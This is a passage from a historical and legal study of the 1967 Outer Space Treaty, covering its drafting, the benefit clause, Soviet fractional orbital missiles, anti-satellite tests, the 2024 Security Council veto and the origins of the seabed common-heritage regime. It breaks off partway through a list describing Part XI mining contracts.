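Between 1958 and 1967 the United Nations grew from 82 members to 123, and most of the new ones had recently been colonies. Western space agencies needed sites in some of these countries, such as Kenya and Algeria, to launch or track spacecraft. American and Soviet officials wanted to discourage the new members from uniting behind inconvenient proposals. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, that was a main reason why both the American and Soviet drafts mentioned exploring space for the benefit of all.

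The Soviet draft had the fuller wording, under which exploration should benefit all peoples "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". This wording was in the preamble, and Brazil insisted on moving it to Article I. India and Egypt agreed, as did the Soviet allies Czechoslovakia and Hungary, whose support suggests that Moscow saw little danger in the change. The subcommittee accepted the move, which put the clause in the treaty's binding text but left it as general as before.

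Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, tried to make the benefit clause more specific. It proposed a new paragraph under which states exploring space would "undertake to accord facilities and to provide possibilities to the non-space powers". The subcommittee left out this paragraph, which would have specified who owed help and who should get it, though still not how much.

What happened to these two amendments is some of the best evidence of what the drafters intended. They considered one sentence that stated a goal and another that created a duty to help, and they kept the first. It is therefore hard to argue that Article I contains the duty Egypt asked for and failed to get, though the article is not meaningless without it.

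Developing countries had more success with equal access. The Soviet draft opened space to all states "without discrimination of any kind". The American delegate thought these words redundant, because the text also included "on a basis of equality", but he withdrew his objection when others insisted.

They mostly failed to restrict what the space powers did. India called it "disastrous" that the ban on weapons did not extend to conventional ones. Egypt wanted to forbid hostile propaganda from broadcasting satellites. In testimony reproduced in Ground Based Space Matters' *Back in the Day* (2023), Goldberg later told senators that the United States could not accept a ban on propaganda because the First Amendment protects free speech. The preamble instead recalls a 1947 General Assembly resolution condemning propaganda likely to threaten peace.

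The most radical demand came from Liberia, which had no seat on the subcommittee. Its president, William Tubman, called for an international moratorium on space exploration lasting up to ten years and asked other African states to lead the negotiations for it, but neither superpower paused its program. Tubman argued that knowledge regularly advanced faster than understanding, citing the cotton gin, which had entrenched slavery, and quantum mechanics, which had led to the atomic bomb. He said that countries too poor to take part in the space race would still suffer from its failures, so they should have a say in whether it went ahead. Unlike Brazil and Egypt, which had asked for a share of what exploration produced, he questioned the right of a few governments to decide on it for everyone.

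### Tracking stations and visits to the Moon

The treaty nearly failed over a dispute about tracking stations on Earth. A station can follow a spacecraft only while the craft is above the horizon, so a space programme needs stations in many parts of the world. The United States had negotiated for sites in countries including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia. The Soviet Union had no comparable network and tried to use the treaty to catch up.

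Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, explained the proposal with three imaginary countries. If country A let country B build a tracking station, A would have to give country C the same opportunity, but A could still refuse both. Trade treaties often contain a similar promise, known as a most-favoured-nation clause.

The Americans objected that the burden would fall on countries without space programmes, and would grow as more states launched satellites. They also argued that a government that refused to share its own stations would not have to grant access to anyone, yet could demand it from countries that had cooperated with others. These were good arguments, although the United States also had an advantage to protect. Twelve countries supported the American position. The Soviet Union offered to pay the hosts' costs, but did not persuade them.

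The subcommittee met again in New York from 12 to 16 September but found no solution. On 22 September the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, said he feared "discrimination" by America's friends. Rusk replied that if the Soviets insisted, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. State Department officials suspected that the Soviets were stalling until political conditions suited them better.

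The Soviet Union eventually gave way. Article X requires a country only to "consider" tracking requests on a basis of equality, and leaves the terms to agreement between the two governments. The Soviet position had few supporters, and it was risky for Moscow because equal access might have entitled the Americans to stations on Soviet soil.

The other long argument was about visits to bases on the Moon. The United States wanted the same right of entry as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union accepted the principle but wanted the two sides to agree on the time of a visit and access to be "on the basis of reciprocity". Other delegations asked what reciprocity meant. A country that never inspected anyone might claim that nobody could inspect it. A state with one base might have the right to visit only one of another state's five bases, and a state with no bases might have no right to visit any.

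Goldberg accepted the word "reciprocity" on the understanding that a country could refuse a visitor only if the visitor's government had refused it first. He also came to see practical reasons to limit visits. An unexpected guest on the Moon could use up oxygen or endanger the crew, and he thought forbidden activity there would be very difficult to hide. Article XII therefore requires reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides can consult and take precautions. Goldberg maintained that this gave the host no veto, but that is not written in the text.

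*The Province of All Mankind* presents the outcome as an exchange in which Moscow dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations and got its conditions on visits. The sequence of events in Dembling and Arons suggests that the two issues were less closely linked. The Americans had conditionally accepted "reciprocity" in Geneva, and in September they themselves proposed the wording on notice. The Soviets then refused to adopt the article formally until the argument over tracking was settled. The delay gave Moscow some bargaining power, but by then it had already obtained most of what it wanted on visits.

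According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Goldberg reported on 30 November that legal questions remained unresolved, including how to define outer space. Eight days later, the negotiators announced agreement on a treaty that left the term undefined. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously on 19 December, sixty countries signed it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October.

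### What the main articles require

Article I contains the benefit clause, establishes the freedom to explore and use space, and guarantees access to every area of celestial bodies. The French delegate said "use" meant exploitation and mentioned mining the Moon as a possible example. Most delegations seem to have agreed.

Delegates debated Article II, which bans national appropriation, for only a few minutes. Austria and Australia later complained that "appropriation" was vague. The Soviet delegate had said it covered national claims based on any human activity in space. Goldberg connected the article to access, since a country that cannot own part of the Moon has no right to keep others out of it.

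Article IV contains two bans. The first forbids parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The second forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which may be used only for peaceful purposes. Several delegations asked why the second ban left out the space between those bodies. It was left out because both superpowers already had military satellites, and arguing over them would have delayed the treaty. The treaty does not let anyone inspect objects in orbit, so the ban on orbiting bombs depends on what each side can detect for itself. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead through part of an orbit.

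Article VI makes a government responsible for everything its nationals, including private companies, do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise those companies. A state therefore cannot avoid its treaty obligations by leaving its space programme to a company. The American draft had no such provision, but the US delegation accepted the Soviet text after a small change of wording. Article VI could also have applied the benefit clause to private profits if Article I had specified what share of them anyone owed.

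### What the Senate heard

At hearings in March and April 1967, Senate Foreign Relations Committee chairman William Fulbright and committee member Albert Gore asked whether Article I would oblige the United States to make its communications satellites available to every country, including those it used for defence. Fulbright thought developing countries might be expecting free use of Comsat, the satellite company that Congress had created.

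Goldberg answered that Article I stated general goals, and that sharing any particular satellite would need a separate agreement. In its report, the committee recorded its own "understanding" that nothing in the benefit clause altered the right of the United States to determine "how it shares the benefits and results of its space activities". This understanding was not part of the treaty and could not bind other parties, but it did show what senators believed they were approving.

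In December Goldberg had described Article I to the United Nations as "a strong safeguard" for states with little or no space programme. He meant that it kept space open to latecomers, which was consistent with his later assurance to senators that the United States had not promised to share the proceeds.

Most of the other questions were about security. Goldberg said that weapons of mass destruction meant nuclear weapons and others with comparable power, such as bacteriological ones, but not conventional arms. Senator Frank Carlson had heard of a plan to put a satellite over Vietnam to light the country all night, and Goldberg said Article IV would not apply to it. JAXA's *Weapon of Mass Destruction* reproduces this exchange.

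Cyrus Vance, testifying for the administration, admitted that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit unnoticed, but argued that so few would not be a serious threat. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the treaty would not reduce American military work in space and would probably increase it, because the country would need more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance. Strom Thurmond, a senator from South Carolina, said the Soviets regarded the treaty as a "scrap of paper". The Senate nevertheless approved it on 25 April by 88 votes to 0.

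The Senate vote is weak evidence that the United States had agreed to give something up, because senators had been told that the benefit clause required no sharing and that military programmes could continue. The ban on claiming the Moon was a firmer commitment, but the administration defended it as a gain because it also bound the Soviet Union.

### What Article I obliges anyone to do

Lawyers have read the benefit clause in three main ways. Hobe, who gives it the most content, argues that it is binding and limits the freedom to use space, because in 1967 only two countries could exercise that freedom. The phrase "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development" would be pointless if it only allowed every country to launch rockets, since most could not build them. Hobe infers that all states should be able to take part in using space and its resources, and that countries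 without the means should get help to develop their own programmes. He does not think the clause forbids making a profit.

On a narrower reading, the clause limits what states may do. It would bar a state from stopping its neighbour's launch of a weather satellite, but would not require it to share weather data. Other parts of the treaty support this reading, especially the ban on discrimination and the duty in Article IX to act with "due regard" for other states' interests. According to a United Nations record of the 1966 talks, the Soviet delegate presented that duty as a long-held principle and linked it to prior discussion of any activity that might hinder others. But if the benefit clause means only this, it adds little to those other provisions.

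On the third reading, the clause is an aspiration that needs further agreements before anyone can apply it. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power stations in orbit, calls it "imperfect legislation". A legal commentary quoted there lists several questions: who decides whether an activity benefits all countries, what happens if new information changes the answer, whether only the exploration must be beneficial or its results too, and whether benefiting a country means giving it a share. With no procedure for settling disputes, each government is likely to follow its own interpretation. Goldberg had told the Senate much the same.

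What states have done since 1967 also counts, because the law of treaties allows later agreements and practice to guide interpretation. Hobe acknowledges that this record is mixed at best for his reading. Intelsat, an organisation of about 140 states, ran communications satellites on a non-profit basis until its privatisation around 2000, which some critics considered contrary to Article I. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions, recognises a principle of equitable access, but in practice it has mostly served whoever applied first. Governments responded by reserving places for satellites that existed only on paper. When the union was receiving 400 to 500 requests a year, only about a tenth of the systems were ever launched.

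Developing countries made their strongest attempt to turn the clause into firm duties in the years before 1996, when the General Assembly adopted its declaration on space benefits. The declaration says cooperation should take particular account of their needs, but it leaves states free to decide how, and how far, they cooperate. Hobe calls this a narrowing of earlier hopes.

Töpfer takes a middle position, which fits this history better than any of the three readings alone. Article I is binding, and governments have given it some practical content through UN programmes for training, technical assistance and access to satellite data. But they have not accepted compulsory technology transfers or a right to a fixed share of profits. The clause requires them to consider other countries' interests, to cooperate and not to shut others out. Töpfer also quotes the legal scholar Rossana Deplano, who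 wrote in 2023 that the provision still raised "interpretive difficulties" about its content and scope.

On this view, a government could breach Article I by excluding another country from space, but it would be much harder to show that a government had breached it by keeping its profits. Italy and Morocco are coordinating preparations for a UN space conference in 2027, and the draft objectives include sharing more of the benefits with developing countries. The objectives refer to "needs and challenges" and do not mention legal obligations.

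## Military and national rivalry in space, 1967 to 2026

The Soviet Union was testing a weapon that travelled through orbit while its diplomats negotiated the ban on nuclear weapons there. American intelligence detected the first test in December 1965. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, counted eleven tests by August 1967. Three were short flights to Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The other eight were meant to reach orbit. Four probably did, the first of them two days before the treaty was signed.

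### How the orbital missile flew

An intercontinental missile normally climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target in a single arc. The new Soviet weapon went into an orbit only about 100 miles up. A rocket engine then slowed it so that it dropped out of orbit before completing a full circuit of the Earth, which is why the Americans called it a "fractional" orbital system. McNamara explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) that the engine would fire about three minutes and 500 miles short of the target. Until then, nobody could tell where the warhead would land. The weapon could also take the longer southern route, over Antarctica, while the main American warning radars faced north.

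These advantages came at the expense of accuracy and payload. Hughes estimated that the weapon would typically miss by 1.5 to 3 nautical miles, much too far to destroy missiles in their silos. McNamara thought the likely targets were the roughly 40 American bomber bases, because bombers need about fifteen minutes' warning to escape. The United States had considered building a similar weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

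### The incomplete orbit

When a reporter asked about the treaty, McNamara answered that the Soviets had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", and this orbit was only fractional. Article IV does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the government's space council, objected the next day. He wrote that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down sooner.

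Welsh was right about the physics, but there were better arguments for McNamara's conclusion. Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, pointed out that nothing suggested the tests had carried nuclear warheads, and that Article IV bans putting such weapons in orbit, not developing missiles that could carry them. He also thought the drafters had meant to stop governments from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, which a missile that stayed in its silo until war began would not do. Keeny worried that McNamara's distinction would cause trouble later, since the same missile could circle the Earth several times. Under that distinction, an unarmed test that did so would look like a breach when it was not one.

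Later that month, the State Department nevertheless told American embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the warhead came down before completing an orbit. That interpretation goes much too far, because it would let a government launch a nuclear bomb into orbit as long as it brought the bomb down within about ninety minutes.

The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* attributes this leniency mainly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington could not finish without Soviet help. Another Space Review essay, *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*, adds that the American reading protected two nuclear-armed American weapons, the Spartan missile interceptor and Program 437's Thor anti-satellite rocket. This second explanation is weaker, because neither weapon went into orbit and both would have been legal even under Welsh's strict reading.

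### Why the Soviets gave it up

The Soviet Union began deploying the missile in 1968. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, the first unit went on duty in August 1969, and the force grew to 18 silos. Testing stopped in 1971, and the missiles left service in 1983.

One explanation is that they lost the advantage of surprise. McNamara said that new over-the-horizon radars would be fully operational by February 1968 and would restore about fifteen minutes' warning. Satellites that could detect a launch from its heat followed in the 1970s. Gyűrösi (2010) argues in *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program* that better warning left the Soviets with an expensive missile carrying a single warhead, while later versions of the same rocket could carry several.

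A 1991 report by the Soviet missile forces attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence in the 1970s, which left the orbital missile with little to evade (cited in Buono, 2025, *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter of *The Province of All Mankind*).

The third explanation is another treaty, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, known as SALT II. It banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name, required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the 18 launchers and allowed it to convert the other six for testing. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

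Testing stopped eight years before SALT II was signed in 1979, so SALT II cannot explain why it stopped. The military explanations are better, though SALT II probably helped to settle when and how the silos closed. There is little evidence that the Outer Space Treaty mattered to the decision. The Soviets did store the warheads separately from the missiles until 1972, but Buono leaves open how much the Outer Space Treaty influenced them. The SALT II negotiators also saw a need to ban these missiles by name, which suggests that they did not think Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty already banned them.

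### Article IV and the three tests

For bombs aimed at the Earth, there is only weak evidence that either superpower gave up a weapon it wanted and could have built. The United States had rejected the idea before the treaty, and the Soviet Union built the version that it could keep on the ground.

The best evidence of a sacrifice concerns missile defence. *Bombs in orbit* reports that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the UN's 1963 statement on orbital weapons to leave room for nuclear-armed interceptors in orbit. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning such a system. The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, wrote that it would violate Article IV of the new treaty because it would station nuclear weapons permanently in space. It is unclear how serious the plan was, so the sacrifice may have been small.

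The Outer Space Treaty did not visibly change American or Soviet conduct. Neither country had bombs in orbit before 1967, neither is thought to have put any there since, and the Soviet missile tests continued after the treaty took effect.

A breach would also have been hard to detect. The Joint Chiefs warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The administration was willing to tolerate a few hidden bombs, as Vance told the Senate, because it thought a force large enough to matter would be too big to hide. Neither superpower wanted outsiders inspecting its satellites, and American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. No institution was responsible for investigating suspicious launches, and when one weapon did arouse suspicion, the government it threatened explained why the weapon was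 legal.

### What the treaty left legal

Article IV's rule on peaceful use applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. *Fifty Years of the Outer Space Treaty* (Lele, 2017) records that the United States had taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, and the Soviet Union had taken it to mean non-military.

The United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's territory from orbit and came to rely on the images to check compliance with arms agreements. Their agreements of 1972 and 1979 forbade each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly satellites. These rules protected spy satellites more specifically than the Outer Space Treaty did. Stein (2026) notes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that the limits on interference lapsed with New START.

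Anti-satellite weapons were also legal, provided they did not station nuclear warheads in space. The Soviet interceptor was itself a satellite. Ground radar tracked the target, a rocket put the interceptor into a nearby orbit, and the interceptor found the target with its own radar and exploded beside it. According to Stein, its development began in 1961, it was in service from 1978 to 1993, and it was last tested in 1982. Other countries preferred missiles that flew straight up at the target.

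| Date | Country | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1968 | Soviet Union | Interceptor satellite | First successful attack on a target satellite |
| September 1985 | United States | Missile fired from a fighter aircraft | Destroyed an ageing research satellite |
| January 2007 | China | Ground-launched missile | Destroyed a weather satellite and left more than 3,000 trackable fragments |
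| February 2008 | United States | Ship-launched missile | Destroyed a failed spy satellite |
| March 2019 | India | Ground-launched missile | Destroyed a small satellite |
| November 2021 | Russia | Ground-launched missile | Destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite; the space station's crew took shelter |

In every case the country attacked its own satellite. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before any activity it expects to interfere harmfully with theirs, but China gave no warning before its 2007 test. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Several dozen countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not.

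Conventional weapons in orbit were also legal. In January 1975 the Soviet Union fired a cannon from its Salyut 3 space station after the crew had left. It also spent years designing orbital platforms armed with missiles and lasers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this research began before President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defences partly based in space, in March 1983. Reagan's announcement made the research more urgent.

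In May 1987 the Soviets launched Polyus, a test craft for the laser platform. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was pursuing better relations with the West, had forbidden anyone to test its laser or targeting system. After launch, Polyus turned through 360 degrees instead of 180, fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

Several rules did limit the arms race in space, though most came from other treaties.

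| Activity | Rule against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | None since 1962 |
| Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | No known case |
| Military bases on the Moon | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | None |
| Claims to the Moon | Outer Space Treaty, Article II | None by any government |
| Missile defences based in space | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Article V, until 2002 | Research, but no deployment |
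| Fractional orbital missiles | SALT II, Article IX | Withdrawn in 1983 |
| Non-nuclear attacks on one's own satellites | No specific ban | Repeated tests |

This table omits the benefit clause in Article I because the clause did not stop any of these activities. A government could say that its spy satellites kept the peace and so benefited everyone, and no court or committee could rule otherwise. The UN's disarmament conference in Geneva has had the prevention of an arms race in space on its agenda since 1982 but has not produced a treaty.

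### The Moon race and Apollo-Soyuz

The benefit clause had no visible effect on the race to the Moon either. President John Kennedy set the American goal in 1961, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966, before the treaty existed. Kennedy had suggested a joint expedition with the Soviets in 1963, but it never happened, and the treaty did not revive the idea. Neither country slowed down after signing. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet programme stayed secret despite the treaty's loose duty to report on space activities, and Moscow did not openly admit that it had been racing until 1989.

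Article II of the Outer Space Treaty affected how the United States presented its victory. The Apollo 11 astronauts planted an American flag in July 1969, and Congress passed a law that year stating that such flags were not a claim of sovereignty. The astronauts also left a plaque that read "We came in peace for all mankind". Claiming the Moon would have breached the treaty, but there is no sign that the United States still wanted to. NASA also practised a kind of benefit-sharing, on terms it chose, by sharing Moon rocks with foreign scientists and exchanging samples with the Soviet Union in 1971.

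Apollo-Soyuz is a better example of cooperation. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit for nearly two days, and their crews visited each other. To make this possible, engineers from the two countries had designed a compatible docking system, and the Soviet side had given up some secrecy by letting Americans see facilities that were normally closed to them.

The timing suggests that better relations between the governments did more than the Outer Space Treaty to bring about the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed on the mission in May 1972, at the same summit that produced the first limits on strategic missiles. Seven months after the docking, the Soviet Union resumed tests of its satellite interceptor, which it had paused for about four years. Plans for further joint flights faded as relations worsened,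 and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again until 1995. The treaty made such a mission easy to justify because it encourages cooperation in general terms, but it did not require this one or keep the partnership going.

### The historians' quarrel

Buono describes how scholars disagree about the treaty. Walter McDougall, writing during the argument over Reagan's missile defences, accepted that it helped space technology develop in an orderly way, but thought it was "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. The political scientist Everett Dolman sees the treaty as disguised rivalry. He thinks it gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion, while the two governments competed to appear more cooperative.

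Hal Brands judges the treaty more favourably. He sees it as part of the Johnson administration's successful effort to slow the arms race, and argues that it created the atmosphere that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile agreements possible. Buono also thinks the restraint was real, but considers it incomplete. He describes the treaty as the product of a long campaign to keep war out of space, and notes that it did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons.

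Their main factual disagreement is whether nuclear weapons in orbit were ever worth having. If they were not, the superpowers gave up nothing. The sceptics can point to McNamara's figures on accuracy and payload. A bomb in permanent orbit also passes over its target only at certain times, and an enemy can track it. The sceptics can also cite the Soviets, who kept their orbital missile in silos, where it was safer, and deployed only 18.

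Soviet planners believed that orbital weapons could attack from unexpected directions and get past missile defences, and spent years acting on that belief. Some American Air Force officers wanted to control space from orbit. Buono suggests that without an agreement, rivalry might have pushed governments towards that vision, even if the weapons were poor. This is plausible, since each side might have built them because the other did, but Buono acknowledges that it is speculation.

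Brands's argument depends less on the weapons' value. Washington's tolerance of the Soviet missile tests fits his view that the space treaty was connected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature eight months after McNamara's news conference. But it does not show that the space treaty made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, since both governments had their own reasons for wanting the latter.

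The sceptics have the stronger argument about bombs aimed at the Earth during the Cold War, but they give too little weight to the nuclear-armed interceptors that the Joint Chiefs had wanted and to the value of a promise made before anyone had a strong reason to break it.

### The 2024 veto and the new interceptors

Such a reason may now exist. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which officials later described as a nuclear device to be placed in orbit. An explosion there would damage satellites over a wide area, and the remaining radiation could disable others over the following weeks. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space.

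On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution drafted by the United States and Japan. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The draft reaffirmed Article IV and urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The second part went further than the treaty, which does not ban development, as Keeny had noted in 1967. Russia called the draft one-sided and wanted a ban on all weapons in space. The Council had rejected a Russian and Chinese amendment calling for this, by seven votes to seven with one abstention, and a separate Russian draft failed by the same vote in May.

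Russia remained bound by Article IV after the veto, but the veto showed that the Security Council cannot act against a suspected breach by one of its permanent members. Baruch had tried to solve the same problem for atomic energy in 1946.

Stein explains why Russian strategists might want such a weapon. During the Cold War the United States had few military satellites, and Moscow could plan to destroy them one by one. It now faces thousands of small commercial satellites, including the Starlink network that Ukraine's army uses, and articles in a Russian defence ministry journal discuss them as military targets. Stein also describes a Russian satellite, in an unusual orbit near a radiation belt, that may have been testing electronics for a nuclear weapon designed to stay in space for a long time. The satellite appears to have failed. The case for keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit is still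 not overwhelming, because an explosion would also damage Russia's own satellites and Russia could launch the warhead from the ground when needed.

The orbital missile has also returned. In 2021 China tested a similar system, with a glider that manoeuvred after leaving orbit. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a second successful test of its Sarmat missile, which can attack the United States from the south. Under the American reading of Article IV in 1967, neither weapon breaches the article while it stays on the ground, and SALT II no longer applies.

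Russia says its concern is American missile defence. President Donald Trump's Golden Dome programme includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. The system could need thousands of them, because satellites in low orbit keep moving and only a few would be near a launch site at any moment (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). The programme's stated purpose is now to stop attacks by "rogue" states and "decapitation" strikes, which are meant to kill a country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). This is narrower than stopping a full Russian attack, but Russian planners may not trust the system to stay limited.

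Article IV does not forbid these interceptors, because they would not carry nuclear warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did forbid them until the United States left it in 2002. The first large Golden Dome tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The Space Force has chosen companies to build prototype interceptors and plans to demonstrate them in flight in 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026).

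## The seabed as common heritage, 1967 to 1994

Three weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, cited it as a precedent for the ocean floor. But he also wanted an agency to manage the seabed's resources and share the proceeds, which governments had not agreed to for space. Governments wrote such an agency into a treaty fifteen years later, then took another twelve years to make it acceptable to most industrial countries.

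### Pardo's speech

Pardo spoke on 1 November 1967, at a morning and an afternoon meeting of the General Assembly's political committee. He drew heavily on a 1965 book by the American geologist John Mero about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore on the deep ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) reproduces the Pacific figures he took from Mero.

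| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at the 1960 rate of use | Years of supply from known reserves on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion tons | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion tons | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion tons | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion tons | 200,000 | 40 |

Mero also calculated that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metals worth $40 to $100. Pardo called commercial exploitation "imminent". He told the delegates that a mining submarine was already under construction, and quoted an American admiral who expected colonies of divers to be living nearly 500 metres down by 1975.

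The law of the time favoured states with the most advanced technology. Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state controlled the seabed off its shores to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to whatever depth the seabed could be exploited. Each advance in technology would therefore move the border outwards. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda concluded that the convention already divided the whole ocean floor among coastal states. On that reading, the owners of islands such as Guam and the Azores would have gained millions of square miles. Pardo predicted a scramble for the seabed bigger than the nineteenth century's scramble for Asia and Africa.

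He expected military plans to speed it up. Governments might put missiles, missile defences and submarine-tracking devices on the ocean floor, then close the waters above to protect them. Tracking devices could also upset the nuclear balance, since missile submarines deter an attack only while nobody can find them.

In the afternoon Pardo proposed that the Assembly declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "a common heritage of mankind", and that a treaty create an agency to control all activity there as a trustee for every country. He did not want the United Nations itself to do this job. He predicted, correctly, that the countries able to exploit the seabed would hardly accept a body in which small states had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union.

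Little in Pardo's proposal was new. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces the idea to nineteenth-century jurists. The president of the UN's 1958 conference on the law of the sea had already called the sea the common heritage of mankind, and in July 1966 President Johnson had said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". But Pardo put a principle, a treaty and an agency before the General Assembly as a single proposal that governments had to respond to. Some suspected a hidden sponsor. An American congressman asked whether Malta was a sounding board for the British, and Pardo replied that nobody had put his government up to it.

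### The declaration of 1970

Governments accepted the phrase more easily than they accepted the agency. In December 1968 the political committee voted 77 to 9, with 18 abstentions, to ask for a study of international machinery for the seabed. The Soviet bloc voted against it, and its main speaker said that joint ownership would serve only "the international imperialist monopolies". The United States, Britain and several other Western countries abstained because they had not decided what kind of system they wanted.

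A year later the developing countries pushed through a resolution telling states and companies not to exploit the deep seabed until an international system existed. It passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against it and said it had no legal force.

The American government was open to sharing, though. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that countries give up all claims to seabed resources under more than 200 metres of water and regard those resources as the common heritage of mankind. An international body would collect "substantial mineral royalties" and spend them mainly on aid to developing countries. His administration followed with a detailed draft treaty in August.

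On 17 December 1970 the General Assembly adopted its Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, including those of the Soviet bloc. The declaration set out the principles that UNCLOS later adopted, including common heritage, the ban on appropriation and "equitable sharing" of the benefits, and called for a treaty to put them into practice.

Developing countries and the United States both voted for the declaration, which was not binding, but they disagreed for more than twenty years about what it meant. It said that the coming international system would govern all mining. Developing countries took this to mean that nobody could mine before the system existed, while the United States thought that mining remained a freedom of the high seas until then, like fishing.

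### Nuclear weapons on the seabed

Pardo's warning about military use of the seabed led to a treaty much sooner. He had quoted an American magazine report that "certain quarters" were considering placing remotely fired nuclear missiles in capsules on the seabed off enemy coasts. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970) records Senator Claiborne Pell, then an American delegate, recalling a similar fear that new technology would make the ocean floor another area of conflict.

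In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all military use of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it had lines of microphones on the ocean floor to detect Soviet submarines. It offered to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and a joint draft that October did the same. Countries without large navies worried about enforcement. Brazil submitted papers on inspection and dispute settlement, and complained that delegates in New York had not received them (the United Nations' *First Committee, 1676th Meeting* (1969)).

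The treaty opened for signature in February 1971. It forbids parties to place nuclear weapons on or under the seabed more than twelve miles from the coast, or to build launchers, storage sites or test sites for them there. A country may still put them within twelve miles of its own shore. The ban does not cover submarines, even when they rest on the bottom, because the negotiators treated them as ships.

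This exception makes the sacrifice look small. By 1967 the United States had 41 submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union was starting to deploy a comparable class. Unlike a capsule, a submarine can move, hide and receive new orders, and it has a crew who can repair the missiles. An enemy who finds a capsule can also tamper with it. The magazine report suggests that some Americans were interested in the idea, but neither superpower is known to have deployed such a weapon. The seabed equipment that the United States valued was its microphones, and it refused to give those up.

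Verification is also weak. A party may observe what others do on the seabed, provided it does not interfere, and then ask for consultations and a joint inspection. If that fails, it can go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Like the ban on bombs in orbit, this one prohibited an unattractive option before anyone had spent much on it, and there was no seabed arms race at the time.

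### One company, two sites

The mining negotiations went much more slowly. The UN's third conference on the law of the sea opened in December 1973. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, wanted an international mining company called the Enterprise to carry out or control all mining, under an authority in which each country had one vote. Most industrial countries wanted an office that would license their companies to mine, with little discretion to refuse.

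In April 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, proposed that private companies and the Enterprise should both mine. That September he also offered to help finance the Enterprise and to include a way of transferring technology to it. His plan became the basis of Part XI of the 1982 convention. The system never operated in its original form, but a hypothetical company shows how it would have worked:

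1. The company finds a member government to sponsor it and pays the International Seabed Authority (ISA) $500,000 to process its application.
2. It surveys an area big enough for two mines, divides it into two sites of equal estimated value and hands over its data on both.
3. The ISA picks one site and keeps it for the Enterprise or a developing country. The company gets a contract for the other and pays $1 million a year until production begins.
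4. Before it starts mining, the company applies for part of a worldwide production quota.
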